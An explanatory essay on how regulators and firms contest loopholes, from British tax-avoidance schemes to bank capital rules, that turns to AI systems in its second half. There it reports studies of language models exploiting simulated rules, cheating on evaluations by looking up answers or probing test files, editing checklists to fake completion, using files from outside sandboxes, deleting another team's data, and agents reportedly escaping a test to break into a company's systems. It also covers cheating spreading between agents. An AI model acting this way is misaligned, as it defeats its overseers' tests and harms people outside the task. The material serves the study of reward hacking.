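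The firms and people subject to the rules can use the same tools. Blair-Stanek and colleagues published only five of their 36 strategies, partly to avoid helping taxpayers, and gave all 36 to researchers at the tax authority. *Legal Zero-Days* describes a more extreme danger, in which an advanced AI system collects flaws in the law and saves them to exploit when they would cause the most disruption.

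The rule-maker has to find nearly every loophole because a firm needs only one. Suppose a rule has ten loopholes and a search has an 80% chance of finding each. The rule-maker will close about eight, and has only an 11% chance of closing all ten. If two remain and a firm searches independently with the same success rate, it has a 96% chance of finding at least one. But if both use the same model, their searches are unlikely to be independent, since the firm's model will tend to miss the same loopholes as the rule-maker's. Searching first is therefore more valuable than this calculation suggests.

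That advantage fades when firms can search the same text with a better model a year later. A rule-maker could repeat the search with each new model, but would also need the power to change the rule quickly. The experts warned about state taxes within weeks of the 2017 law, but more than 30 states were still using the workaround six years later.

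## What happens when regulators keep closing loopholes?

When regulators close a loophole, firms often look for another, and regulators then write a new rule to close that one too. The economist Edward Kane named this cycle the regulatory dialectic. *The Inevitability of Shadowy Banking* (Kane, 2013) describes a game with "no stationary equilibrium", meaning that it never reaches a state that neither side wants to change.

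When regulators keep closing loopholes, how much of the time the rules work depends on how long each side takes. Suppose firms take A months to get round each new rule, and regulators then take R months to close the loophole. If firms use one loophole at a time, the rules work for A/(A + R) of the time. If each side takes 12 months, the rules work half the time. If firms take 6 months and regulators take 18, the rules work only a quarter of the time.

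Kane argued in 1981 that American banks were responding sooner to changes in technology and markets, and regulators later, because those changes were becoming faster and less predictable. The argument assumes that bank managers adapt more efficiently, on average, than managers at the agencies that compete to regulate them. Kane offered this as a hypothesis to explain the banking history of the 1960s and 1970s, but did not measure the two lags. A simpler explanation is that inflation pushed market interest rates above the caps on deposits and better technology made it cheaper to move money, so evasion would have sped up even if regulators had not slowed down.

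In the 2013 paper, Kane says regulators are slow partly because officials don't like to close a loophole until they understand its effects, and by then many firms may depend on it. For example, American deposit insurance covers $250,000 per depositor at each bank, but a network called CDARS splits larger deposits among member banks so that up to $50 million is insured. More than 3,000 institutions had joined, and Kane thinks that such wide use gives a scheme something like a squatter's right. If so, a slow regulator may never close the loophole.

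### Two decades of British tax schemes

Records kept by Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), allow a partial test of Kane's argument. Since August 2004, the Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes (DOTAS) rules have required anyone who sells certain kinds of tax avoidance scheme to describe each one to HMRC, normally within five days of first marketing it. HMRC gives the scheme a number, which users must put on their tax returns.

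In one common scheme, a contractor who earns £50,000 might receive £10,000 as salary and £40,000 as an interest-free loan that nobody expects her to repay. The aim is to avoid tax on the £40,000, since loans, unlike salary, aren't normally taxable. HMRC calls this disguised remuneration and says the tax is still legally due.

Promoters disclosed 2,289 tax avoidance schemes in the first eight years of Britain's disclosure rules, known as DOTAS, according to the National Audit Office's *Tax avoidance* (2012). Over the same period HMRC, the tax authority, initiated 93 changes to tax law to reduce avoidance, though some might have happened without DOTAS.

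Disclosure could make the regulator's lag very short. Before 2004 HMRC mostly learned of schemes from tax returns, which arrived months after the end of the tax year. On 5 March 2012 a promoter disclosed a scheme that used a property business to create artificial losses. On 13 March ministers announced a change in the law that applied from that day. If promoters took six months to design each replacement, fixes this fast would keep the law effective about 96% of the time.

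But the National Audit Office chose that case as an example of prompt action, and other cases took years. A promoter disclosed a scheme involving employee trusts in July 2007. HMRC started opening enquiries in September 2008 and expected the first tribunal hearing in 2013. The main laws against disguised remuneration and similar schemes came in 2003, 2007 and 2011. A further measure, the loan charge, imposed a new tax on people with outstanding loans from such schemes. The government announced it in 2016 and Parliament enacted it in 2017, according to HM Treasury's *Loan Charge Review 2025 Government Response* (2025). The gaps between these measures were roughly four, four and five years, so the cycle wasn't getting faster.

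Promoters of tax avoidance schemes also responded to narrow fixes with new variants. HMRC counted 82 versions of the partnership loss scheme, in which members of a partnership inflated its losses and set them against their other income. After a law restricted these schemes in March 2007, promoters developed others that used tax relief on interest payments instead. By 2012 the interest schemes had about 900 users and put an estimated £1.1 billion of tax at risk. Nobody seems to have dated enough of these variants to say whether promoters were getting faster at developing them.

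### Why the number of disclosures fell

Disclosures fell steeply after the second year. The counts in the table come from *The Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes Regime* (Devereux, Freedman and Vella, 2012), a study for the National Audit Office. The disclosure years start in April and the legislation years in June.

| Year | Schemes disclosed | Disclosed schemes that led to a change in the law |
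|---|---|---|
| 2005–06 | 607 | 224 |
| 2006–07 | 346 | 177 |
| 2007–08 | 277 | 104 |
| 2008–09 | 130 | 40 |
| 2009–10 | 177 | 15 |
| 2010–11 | 118 | 9 |

The figures in the second column fell even faster than those in the first, from over a third of the year's disclosures to less than a tenth. HMRC says this happened because earlier patches had worked. Promoters had fewer good ideas left, and HMRC could defeat most of the new schemes under existing law.

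Devereux and colleagues give two other possible reasons for the fall in disclosures. Promoters may have reported too much at first, out of caution, or they may have learned to avoid the disclosure rules. HMRC's head of anti-avoidance said that people were applying "their ingenuity to getting round the disclosure requirement". The government also kept amending DOTAS to make it harder to avoid, which suggests that avoidance of the rules explains part of the fall.

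Events after 2014 support this view. That year HMRC gained the power to demand disputed tax up front from users of certain schemes, and disclosing a scheme under DOTAS was one of the things that could trigger a demand. HMRC's *Section 7* (2020) reports that disclosures fell from 38 in 2013–14 to 9 the next year, and that none of the 9 was for a disguised remuneration scheme covered by the loan charge. Yet about as many people as before were using avoidance schemes. Tax Journal's *Avoidance schemes on the rise* reports a later HMRC estimate that users increased from 22,000 to 30,000 in the five years to 2018–19.

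The new power can't explain the whole fall, because disclosures had already dropped from 129 to 38 in the two years before it. But this is still a clear case of Goodhart's law, because the number of disclosures was a rough guide to the amount of avoidance only until disclosure became expensive. Anyone who relied on that number after 2014 would have concluded that avoidance had almost disappeared.

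### Less money, fewer promoters, more users

Other measures show progress. HMRC's *Closing in on promoters of marketed tax avoidance* (2025) estimates that the tax lost to schemes sold to individuals fell from £1.5 billion in 2005–06 to about £0.5 billion. Three months later, HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2025) put the loss at £0.2 billion for 2023–24, but it used a new method, so the further drop may not be real. HMRC had issued scheme numbers to about 450 promoters by 2008. It thought 50 to 100 promoters were active in 2012, and 20 to 30 in 2025.

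ICAEW's *HMRC releases tax avoidance scheme summary* puts the number of individuals using tax avoidance schemes at about 31,000 in 2020–21, down from a peak in 2017–18, but HMRC counted about 36,000 in 2022–23.

The money lost could fall while the number of users rose because the customers changed. In 2012 the tax at risk averaged £250,000 per user in partnership loss schemes and £37,500 in schemes that paid contractors through loans. Disguised remuneration now dominates the market. Many of its users are contractors and agency workers on middle incomes, and some may not know they are in a scheme.

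One person told Devereux and colleagues that the tighter the rules, "the wackier the schemes". Tax advisers told the National Audit Office that the sellers had changed too, with the large accountancy firms less active and small specialists now selling most schemes. This fits the American evidence that banks with a valuable business to protect made less use of trust-preferred securities. Repeatedly closing loopholes may drive out the firms with a reputation to lose and leave those that sanctions affect least.

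For years the sanctions were also weak. Between September 2007 and late 2012 HMRC opened 365 enquiries into promoters who might have failed to disclose, and obtained 11 penalties of £5,000 each. Promoters could usually defend themselves by producing a lawyer's opinion that the scheme didn't need to be disclosed. Penalties have since become much larger. By the end of 2024 HMRC had issued 21, worth over £41 million in total, to promoters who ignored orders to stop selling a scheme. However, TaxWatch's *Is HMRC fighting the right fight on avoidance schemes?* (2024) doubted that HMRC would ever collect a particular £1 million penalty.

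The evidence on whether avoidance became costlier is indirect, because there is no published series of scheme prices. HMRC won 51 of the 60 avoidance judgments between April 2010 and late 2012. At those odds, a scheme that would save £100,000 of tax is worth £15,000 on average, before fees and interest. But HMRC had started only 110 court cases in that period and had 41,000 avoidance cases open, so many users could expect to keep the money for years while they waited for a decision. The 2014 power to demand tax up front was meant to remove that advantage. It probably made disclosed schemes much less attractive, but it also gave promoters a stronger reason not to disclose.

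So the British record supports Kane's claim that regulators and those they regulate keep responding to each other, but not the claim that regulators inevitably fall further behind. It can't show how much of the improvement came from closing loopholes. Both the National Audit Office and Devereux and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of DOTAS from changes in corporate governance, public attitudes and the economy.

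### When repeated correction converges

In theory, repeated correction can work very well, as Paul Glasserman and Wanmo Kang showed in 2014 for the risk weights in bank capital rules. In their model, a regulator who adjusts the weights after watching what a bank holds ends up with the same weights as a regulator who knew from the start how profitable each asset was.

Their bank likes profit and dislikes risk. In the simplest case, where all assets are equally risky and their returns are unrelated, its holding of asset *i* is

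x<sub>i</sub> = (μ<sub>i</sub> − λw<sub>i</sub>) / (γσ²).

Here μ<sub>i</sub> is the expected profit per dollar, w<sub>i</sub> the risk weight, λ the shadow cost of the capital rule, σ² the variance of the return and γ the bank's dislike of risk. If the regulator makes each weight proportional to profit, so that w<sub>i</sub> = cμ<sub>i</sub>, every holding shrinks by the same fraction, λc. The bank takes less risk overall and has no reason to shift from one asset to another. The risk weight can be based on profit because this bank already allows for risk when it chooses its assets.

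The regulator doesn't know the profits, but can learn about them from the bank's choices. Suppose that without a rule, a bank would hold $60 billion of asset A and $30 billion of asset B. The regulator wants to shrink the bank's holdings to $60 billion in total without changing the two-to-one mix. The regulator starts with equal weights. In each later round, it sets the weights in proportion to the bank's last holdings and adjusts the overall strictness to keep the total at $60 billion.

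| Round | Weights, A to B | Holding of A | Holding of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1 | $45 billion | $15 billion |
| 2 | 3 to 1 | $37.5 billion | $22.5 billion |
| 3 | 5 to 3 | $41.3 billion | $18.8 billion |
| 4 | 11 to 5 | $39.4 billion | $20.6 billion |
| Eventually | 2 to 1 | $40 billion | $20 billion |

In the first round the bank moves towards A, which earns more for the same weight. The regulator overcorrects, but the error halves each time.

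The result is fragile even in this example. If the regulator wanted to shrink the bank to $30 billion, the same procedure would lead the bank to hold $30 billion of A and no B in the first round, then no A and $30 billion of B in the second. The regulator would have to change the weights more gradually to avoid these swings.

The other assumptions matter more in practice. They are that the list of assets is fixed, that the assets' profitability stays the same between rounds, that the regulator sees everything the bank holds, and that the bank ignores how its current choices affect later weights. A bank that understood the procedure might hold less of A for one round to get a lower weight on it later. Conduits broke the assumption that the regulator sees all holdings, because they took loans out of the figures that the weights applied to. British promoters broke the assumption of a fixed list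 whenever they designed a new scheme.

The disagreement with Kane is therefore mostly about whether firms can keep inventing new options. Repeated corrections to the rules can converge when firms choose from a fixed set of options that the regulator can see, but convergence is not guaranteed when firms can add new ones.

### A simulation of firms that learn

Xufeng He used the simulation of firms and regulators described earlier to compare several ways of updating a rule. Each market has 80 firms, which choose among seven strategies ranging from doing more than the law requires to openly breaking it. The firms learn which strategies pay and copy profitable competitors. The table shows averages over the last part of 30 runs. Boundary mass is the share of firms whose actual conduct is just inside the legal limit.

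| Rules | Boundary mass | Harm to consumers | Rule churn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague, never updated | 0.367 | 0.175 | 0 |
| Machine-readable, never updated | 0.411 | 0.202 | 0 |
| Machine-readable, ordinary updates | 0.409 | 0.194 | 0.244 |
| Machine-readable, regulator that learns by trial and error | 0.382 | 0.183 | 3.111 |
| Machine-readable, with random audits and an outcome check | 0.380 | 0.177 | 0.200 |

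Machine-readable rules, which a computer can apply, let firms see more exactly where the limit is. In the simulation, these rules led more firms to move close to the limit. In ordinary updates, the regulator changed the limit or the audit rate after seeing harm or clustering. These updates reduced boundary mass, a measure of clustering near the limit, by only 0.002, which could be chance.

The last design made audits less predictable and let the regulator intervene when a firm seemed to be causing harm, even if the firm was within the limit. It reduced boundary mass by 0.032 compared with fixed machine-readable rules, and the expected number of audits did not increase. But boundary mass was still higher than under vague rules, and harm was about the same. The share of firms using the strategy that relied most on loopholes rose slightly, from 0.114 to 0.126, so some of the evasion had changed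 form.

Most of the reduction in harm came from the outcome check. In a smaller set of runs, harm was 0.177 with the full design, 0.179 without the random element and 0.197 without the outcome check. With neither feature and the audit rate raised by a third, harm was still 0.196.

All of these numbers depend on parameters that He invented, including how much each strategy costs a firm, how much harm it does, and how delayed and imprecise the regulator's signal of that harm is. The results held up when He varied some of the parameters, but none of the parameters came from a real industry. The simulation therefore shows that clearer rules could encourage firms to operate close to the limit and that an outcome check could help, but it can't predict how large either effect would be in a real market. Its measures of success also leave out what honest firms spend on working out what a vague rule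 means, and reducing that spending is one of the main arguments for clear rules.

### Choosing a kind of patch

A narrow rule stops one known scheme. It is quick to write, and honest taxpayers can easily tell whether it affects them. But Devereux and colleagues warn that each new rule makes the law longer and more complicated, and that its detailed wording may create another loophole. It may also give the impression that similar schemes are lawful until Parliament stops them too. They also point out that unless Parliament backdates the rule, people who have already used the scheme keep their gain, or HMRC has to fight them in court under the old law.

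A broad standard describes the kind of behaviour the rule-maker wants to stop, so it can cover variants nobody has thought of yet, but it also covers ordinary behaviour. The first test under the UK's Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes (DOTAS) rules is whether a tax advantage is one of the main benefits of an arrangement. A husband's gift of shares to his wife so that both can use their tax-free allowances would meet that test, although Parliament deliberately allows such gifts. DOTAS therefore has a second test, a list of suspicious features called hallmarks, such as whether a promoter could charge a premium fee.

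Some advisers find even the hallmarks "fuzzy", according to the summary of responses to HMRC's *Closing in on promoters of marketed tax avoidance* (2025). The government had proposed up to two years in prison for failing to disclose a scheme. Advisers warned that honest firms would spend more time checking their advice and might report harmless arrangements to be safe, while promoters carried on ignoring the rules. Too many reports can also hide the important ones. HMRC hasn't complained of this problem, but New York State's tax department received over 28,000 disclosure statements for 2005 and 2006 under the American system.

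A **general anti-avoidance rule** is a standard that applies across much of the tax system and lets the authorities cancel the benefit of a scheme that follows the letter of the law. Kane compares regulation to parenting and points out that parents can punish a child for exploiting a loophole as if the child had broken the rule. A general anti-avoidance rule gives tax authorities some of that power.

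The drawback of a general anti-avoidance rule is uncertainty about which lawful arrangements will survive. An independent review led by the barrister Graham Aaronson advised against a broad rule for Britain and recommended a narrower one aimed at abusive schemes, which Parliament passed in 2013. Devereux and colleagues expected it to reduce the need for specific patches only if the courts gave it full effect and HMRC was willing to rely on it. The rule did not end the trade in avoidance schemes, since HMRC counted some 36,000 users nine years later. But without a comparison group, we can't tell how many there would have been without the rule.

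If two close substitutes face the same rule, firms gain nothing by relabelling one as the other. China's uniform furniture tariffs are the best evidence for this, and Spain and Portugal applied the same idea to loans held in conduits.

Britain is trying something similar with contractors' pay. Many disguised remuneration schemes work through umbrella companies, which employ contractors on behalf of other businesses. The government said that from April 2026 it would make recruitment agencies, or the client if there is no agency, responsible for any tax that an umbrella company fails to deduct.

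Equal treatment has a drawback when the difference between two rules served a purpose. A government that taxes all furniture at the same rate can no longer use a low rate to help people who buy cheap furniture. The rule-maker also has to identify the close substitutes, and evasion may move to whatever falls just outside the new rule. For example, the automatic exchange of account information did not cover cryptocurrencies and real estate for a long time.

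**Checks on outcomes.** A regulator can also check the result the rule is meant to produce, as in the last design in He's simulation. A firm that finds a new loophole then gains little if the harm still shows. But the regulator must be able to measure the harm and work out who caused it. Some honest firms will face investigation because of bad luck or measurement error, and firms can't be sure in advance that following the written rule is enough.

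The harm must also appear soon enough for the regulator to act on it. Defaults on the assets in commercial paper conduits were so rare before 2007 that a regulator checking for losses would have found almost nothing wrong while the market was doubling in size.

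## How well do patches hold against AI models trained to score well?

To automate the contest between regulators and firms, Liu and colleagues trained a language model to score well under simulated rules and had their system patch each loophole it found. The model found more than half of the loopholes that real authorities had to close. But an untrained copy did nearly as well. A simulation also can't show how long a patch would last in a real market.

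### Seventy-two simulated rule systems

Their collection, SocioHack, contains 72 rule systems. For 32 of them, Liu and colleagues took real rules, such as those on drug patents and airline tickets, and removed the patches that authorities had later added. Another 20 contain planted loopholes. The last 20 retell the planted cases in invented worlds, such as a magical academy, so that the model can't recognise a real institution.

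In the airline case, the model plays a traveller who earns a point for every dollar saved and 50 points for arriving. It receives the rules and the point values, with no instruction to look for loopholes, and writes a plan in ordinary English. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, matches the plan to actions on a fixed list hidden from the first model, works out their consequences and adds up the points.

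The model writes six plans in each round. A plan that violates an existing patch earns nothing. Any other plan earns 1 if it beats the best score so far and 0.5 if it doesn't, plus up to 1 more for its rank among the six. The system uses these rewards to train the model by reinforcement learning. Before the next round, it writes a patch against each exploit that succeeded and shows the patch to the model along with the other rules. A standard run has ten rounds, or 60 plans.

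Liu and colleagues then checked the plans against the patches they had removed. On average across the historical rule systems, the trained model's plans exploited the loopholes behind 61.25% of those patches. The table compares this with three methods that were allowed the same number of plans but involved no training.

| Method | Real rules | Planted loopholes | Invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
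| 60 plans at once, with no feedback | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompts with a growing list of patches | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary search, which combines and alters good plans | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

On the real rules, the trained model did only 7.5 percentage points better than the same model did without training when it wrote 60 plans in one go. On the other two sets, it didn't beat the best untrained method. The experiment is therefore good evidence that language models readily propose loopholes when asked for a high score, but weaker evidence that training makes them much better at it.

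Some of the plans may have come from memory, since the historical loopholes were all public. One airline loophole is hidden-city ticketing, in which a traveler to Chicago buys a cheaper ticket to Denver with a stop in Chicago and gets off at the stop. A single plan by the trained model matched nine of the ten real airline patches because it listed many such tricks together, so the matches shouldn't be counted as nine separate discoveries.

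The invented worlds are a check on memory. The models still found 51% to 61% of the loopholes planted there, so they can evidently do more than recite famous cases. But the researchers had made sure that somebody could find each planted loophole, so these may be easier to find than loopholes in a new law.

In the drug patent case, the model's first patch matched an American reform of 2003, which let a drug maker delay a generic competitor only once, for 30 months. The next patches matched a 2013 court ruling on payments to keep generics off the market, and later ones matched bills that Congress had still not passed in 2026. The patches may have followed the historical order because companies and models both find the easiest loopholes first, or because the model's training data included the history. Ten years separated the reform from the ruling, but only a few rounds separated the matching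 patches, so a round doesn't correspond to a fixed number of months.

### Larger penalties and longer runs

Liu and colleagues also tested whether harsher penalties would stop the model from searching for loopholes. In a social media case, the penalty for a suspended account was normally 100 points. They multiplied penalties like this by values from 0 to 20, which raised the penalty for a suspension to as much as 2,000 points. Higher penalties delayed the first successful loophole but hardly changed how many the model eventually found.

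A good loophole avoids the penalty altogether, much as a shell company kept its owner out of reach of the Swiss withholding tax. But the result is also partly due to how the experiment calculated rewards. The reward depends on a plan's rank among six, so a plan may come last whether it loses 100 points or 2,000. A larger penalty matters only when it changes the order of the plans or stops one from setting a new record. The test is therefore weak evidence about fines on firms, which care how much money they lose.

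In five of the historical cases, Liu and colleagues extended the run from 10 rounds to 100.

| Rule system | Loopholes found | Patches in force at the end | Round with the best score, counting from 0 | Real patches rediscovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 80% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 70% |
| NBA salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 30% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 70% |
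| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 80% |

The number of loopholes kept rising, but the best scores came in the first half of the run or shortly after. Liu and colleagues conclude that the cycle of finding and patching loopholes never reaches a stable state. They also noticed that later plans often kept the old trick and only adapted its wording to the patches, so some of the 219 loopholes may be variants of the same trick.

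The scores suggest that patches hold better than a count of loopholes would imply. If later loopholes earn less, the patches have kept some of their effect even though the model still finds ways round them. In the last round, one of the six plans (17%) passed in the airline case and none passed in the other four cases, so one plan passed out of 30. The patches may have been working by then, or the list may have grown too long for the model to satisfy. A count of loopholes doesn't show which explanation is right or how much of a patch's effect remains.

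The way the plans were judged also limits the results. A language model decided whether each plan exploited the loophole behind a real patch. It agreed with human judgments on 93 of 100 sampled pairs, although the two people who first labelled them agreed on only 83. The simulator was less reliable at turning plans into actions, since both human checkers accepted its interpretation in only 81% of cases. No real airline or court could respond to the plans, so a plan that a court would have rejected could still score well.

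SocioHack also doesn't provide a scaling law, a formula for how the results change as models grow. The main model has about 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Two smaller models from a related family, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, rediscovered 51.9% and 51.6% of the historical patches, so more than doubling the size made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues didn't train any of the leading companies' closed models.

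### The nearest unblocked strategy

AI safety researchers have a general argument for why patches fail, known as the nearest unblocked strategy problem. An optimizer chooses the plan with the highest score. If that plan is harmful and somebody bans it, the optimizer takes the best plan that remains. Plans that closely resemble the banned one probably score almost as well, because they share most of the features that gave it a high score, and they are likely to do much the same harm.

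*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a home robot with the goal of minimising visible clutter, which might hide things in the wrong cabinets or under tables. Suppose the robot earns one point for each item out of sight and works for an hour. Tidying properly takes three minutes per item, so it earns 20 points. Stuffing items into the nearest cabinet earns 60. If the owner bans that, the robot can still earn 50 by hiding items under the table, and if the owner bans that too, it can earn 40 by hiding them behind the sofa. Tidying properly earns the most only once the owner has banned every hiding place worth more than 20 points.

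Changing what the robot earns points for would be quicker. If it earned a point only for an item in its proper place, hiding items anywhere else would earn it nothing. Like other checks on outcomes, this is difficult because somebody has to be able to tell where each item belongs.

A patch can also create new loopholes. In the early 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat used a program called Eurisko to design fleets for a wargame tournament. The rules required each fleet to keep some ships back as fuel carriers. Eurisko used warships for this, and swapped them with damaged ships at the front. The organisers made swapping slower from 1982. According to Lenat, the changes introduced more loopholes than they removed. One new trick was for a damaged ship to sink itself so that it wouldn't slow down the fleet.

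The usual reply is that a learner can generalize. After two corrections, most people would understand that the owner wants a tidy house and would not need a separate ban for the sofa. A modern language model was trained on a lot of text about tidy houses and may well generalize in the same way. If so, each patch could prevent many cheats that it doesn't name.

Understanding the purpose isn't enough, though, if training keeps rewarding something else. A robot could know what its owner wants, but if hiding things behind the sofa still earns 40 points and honest work earns 20, further training will tend to strengthen the hiding. The reply is more convincing for a finished model that reads a new instruction than for one still being trained on a flawed reward.

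In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) tested 22 finished models on 23 computer security puzzles, each with a hidden piece of text to find. Cheating meant looking up a published solution or taking the answer from the test's own files. Each model attempted the puzzles under three sets of instructions.

| Instructions | Tasks with attempted cheating | Tasks solved honestly |
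|---|---|---|
| No rule about cheating | 33.0% | 26.1% |
| A short ban | 18.6% | 36.0% |
| A detailed ban with a threat of failure | 8.5% | 34.4% |

The detailed ban cut attempted cheating by about three-quarters. Honest solutions became more common, perhaps because models that would have looked up the answer now had to try the puzzle.

Kouremetis and colleagues also found signs of substitution. The number of tasks in which a model searched the web for answers fell from 161 with no rule to 25 under the detailed ban, while the number in which it probed the test's files rose from 15 to 20. Seven models that had never probed the files began to do so. But the five extra cases offset only about 4% of the 136-case fall in web searches, which is a small leakage share. Both bans covered both kinds of cheating, so the models that switched were breaking another part of the same rule rather than moving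 to a permitted substitute.

The study can't show whether the models generalized, because the detailed ban named the main cheats as well as stating that the solution had to be genuine. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) describes a better test, which plants detectable exploits in coding tasks and varies how much the instructions reveal about them. A model that has understood the purpose of the instructions should avoid even an exploit they don't mention.

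### Do more capable models game more?

In an early study, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of different capabilities on flawed rewards and found that more capable agents often earned more reward while doing worse at the real task. In a traffic simulation that rewarded high average speed, a small model let its car merge onto the motorway. A larger one stopped the car before it merged, which kept the other traffic moving fast but left the passenger stuck.

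In one task from *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024), a language model could reach a high score only by editing a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. GPT-4o mini never did this in 10,000 single attempts. When it could see its score, reflect and try again, it did so in 2% of runs, and other models did so in up to 97%. The more capable models tended to find the trick in fewer attempts.

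Both studies mainly measure whether a model can find a way to game its reward. A finished model's cheating rate also depends on whether it uses what it finds:

cheating rate = share of tasks where it finds a cheat × share of those cheats it uses.

Suppose an older model finds a way to cheat in 20% of tasks and uses it half the time, so it cheats in 10% of tasks. A newer model finds one in 80% of tasks but uses it only 5% of the time, so it cheats in 4%. The newer model cheats less even though it is far better at finding loopholes. If developers then train both models in a way that rewards cheating, both will use a larger share of the cheats they find. If they used every one, the newer model would cheat four times as often as the older one.

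By 2026, tests of finished models no longer showed cheating simply rising with capability. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, looked for cheating in its own computer security tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model checked for cheating tried to cheat at least some of the time, but more capable models did not consistently cheat more or less. AISI thinks cheating depends on the details of training, including training meant to make models behave well, as well as on capability.

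The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that AISI ran each model 475 times and found cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. But the evaluation group METR found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested before, according to the news site Forkast.

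Kouremetis and colleagues found no link between capability and cheating either. With no rule against cheating, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each passed 19 of the 23 puzzles, but Opus tried to cheat on 65% of them and GPT-5.5 on 22%. Under the detailed ban, Opus didn't try to cheat on any. An older DeepSeek model was the only one that never cheated, and it passed none of the puzzles when there was no ban.

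The safety company Gray Swan tested 20 models on 25 scenarios for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that, in the same ranking, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

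On these figures, some of the strongest models cheat least. But the seven lowest rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the ranking may reflect how those companies train their models more than how capable the models are.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes Anthropic's tests of two models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment). Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. This is clear evidence that a new model need not game more than the last. However, Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

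### Why the rates don't form one trend

A trend line through these percentages over time would be meaningless, because the tests count different things.

| Test | What counts as cheating | Rates |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Going outside the scope or rules of a security test | 9.1% to 14.1% for four of the models |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | Looking up or extracting a puzzle's answer | 0% to 65% with no rule against it |
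| Gray Swan | Fooling the scorer, defeating a task's purpose or overstepping a boundary | 0.8% to 62.8% |
| Anthropic's sandbox test | Using files or passwords from outside the sandbox | 39% for Mythos 5, 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 |

Gray Swan's definition is especially broad. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent assigned to free space in a shared file store that deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was still using. That is careless and perhaps dishonest, but it's a different failure from looking up the answer to a puzzle.

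Even one evaluator can find very different rates of gaming on different tasks. Kouremetis and colleagues cite METR's finding that leading models gamed 0.7% of runs on a general set of tasks and over 30% on a set of research engineering tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) compared models across 21 games with planted exploits and found that a model's rate in one setting didn't predict its rate in another. Rates didn't carry over even between games with the same type of exploit, partly because some exploits were easier to find.

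AISI's monitor may also miss some cheating, so AISI treats its rates as minimums. If newer models hide their cheating better, the measured rate could stay flat while the true rate rises. Goodhart's law could also apply again if developers train their models on tasks like the published tests, because the measured rate could then fall while behaviour elsewhere stays the same.

A cheating rate also doesn't measure how much damage each case does. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped a controlled test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for answers to a security evaluation. AISI points out that the consequences of cheating could grow as models become more capable, even if they don't cheat more often.

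### Cheating that spreads between agents

How much an agent cheats can also depend on what other agents are doing. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the fault.

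Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Working alone, it cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's earlier code, marked as accepted or rejected. With the same model and the same rule, 94% of agents that could see a teammate's accepted cheat cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, 33% of the team agents cheated, even though the record was still empty and gave them no earlier cheating to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions stating that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid added that sentence to the instructions of agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated once it was removed from theirs.

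Agents often cheated even after seeing that a cheat had been rejected. When a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised its author, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Although the rejected code was marked as unacceptable, agents could still learn from it how to pass the test.

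As with commercial paper conduits, copying a scheme is easier than inventing one. If a developer rejects the first cheat but leaves it in a shared record, the rejection stops only that one case, and every other agent may learn the method from the record.

Warnings worked better if they came early. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record didn't show whether the cheat had been accepted, and 82% cheated if it showed that the cheat had been accepted. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, which would also remove the reward for fitting the visible tests.

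Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted cheater was enough to start it. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but to only 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

None of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on a second problem, so the spread didn't continue everywhere. In a separate experiment where the same conversation continued, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those who started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32%. The habit seems to have lasted mainly within a conversation, which fits the set-up, since Vaid didn't retrain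 the models between problems.

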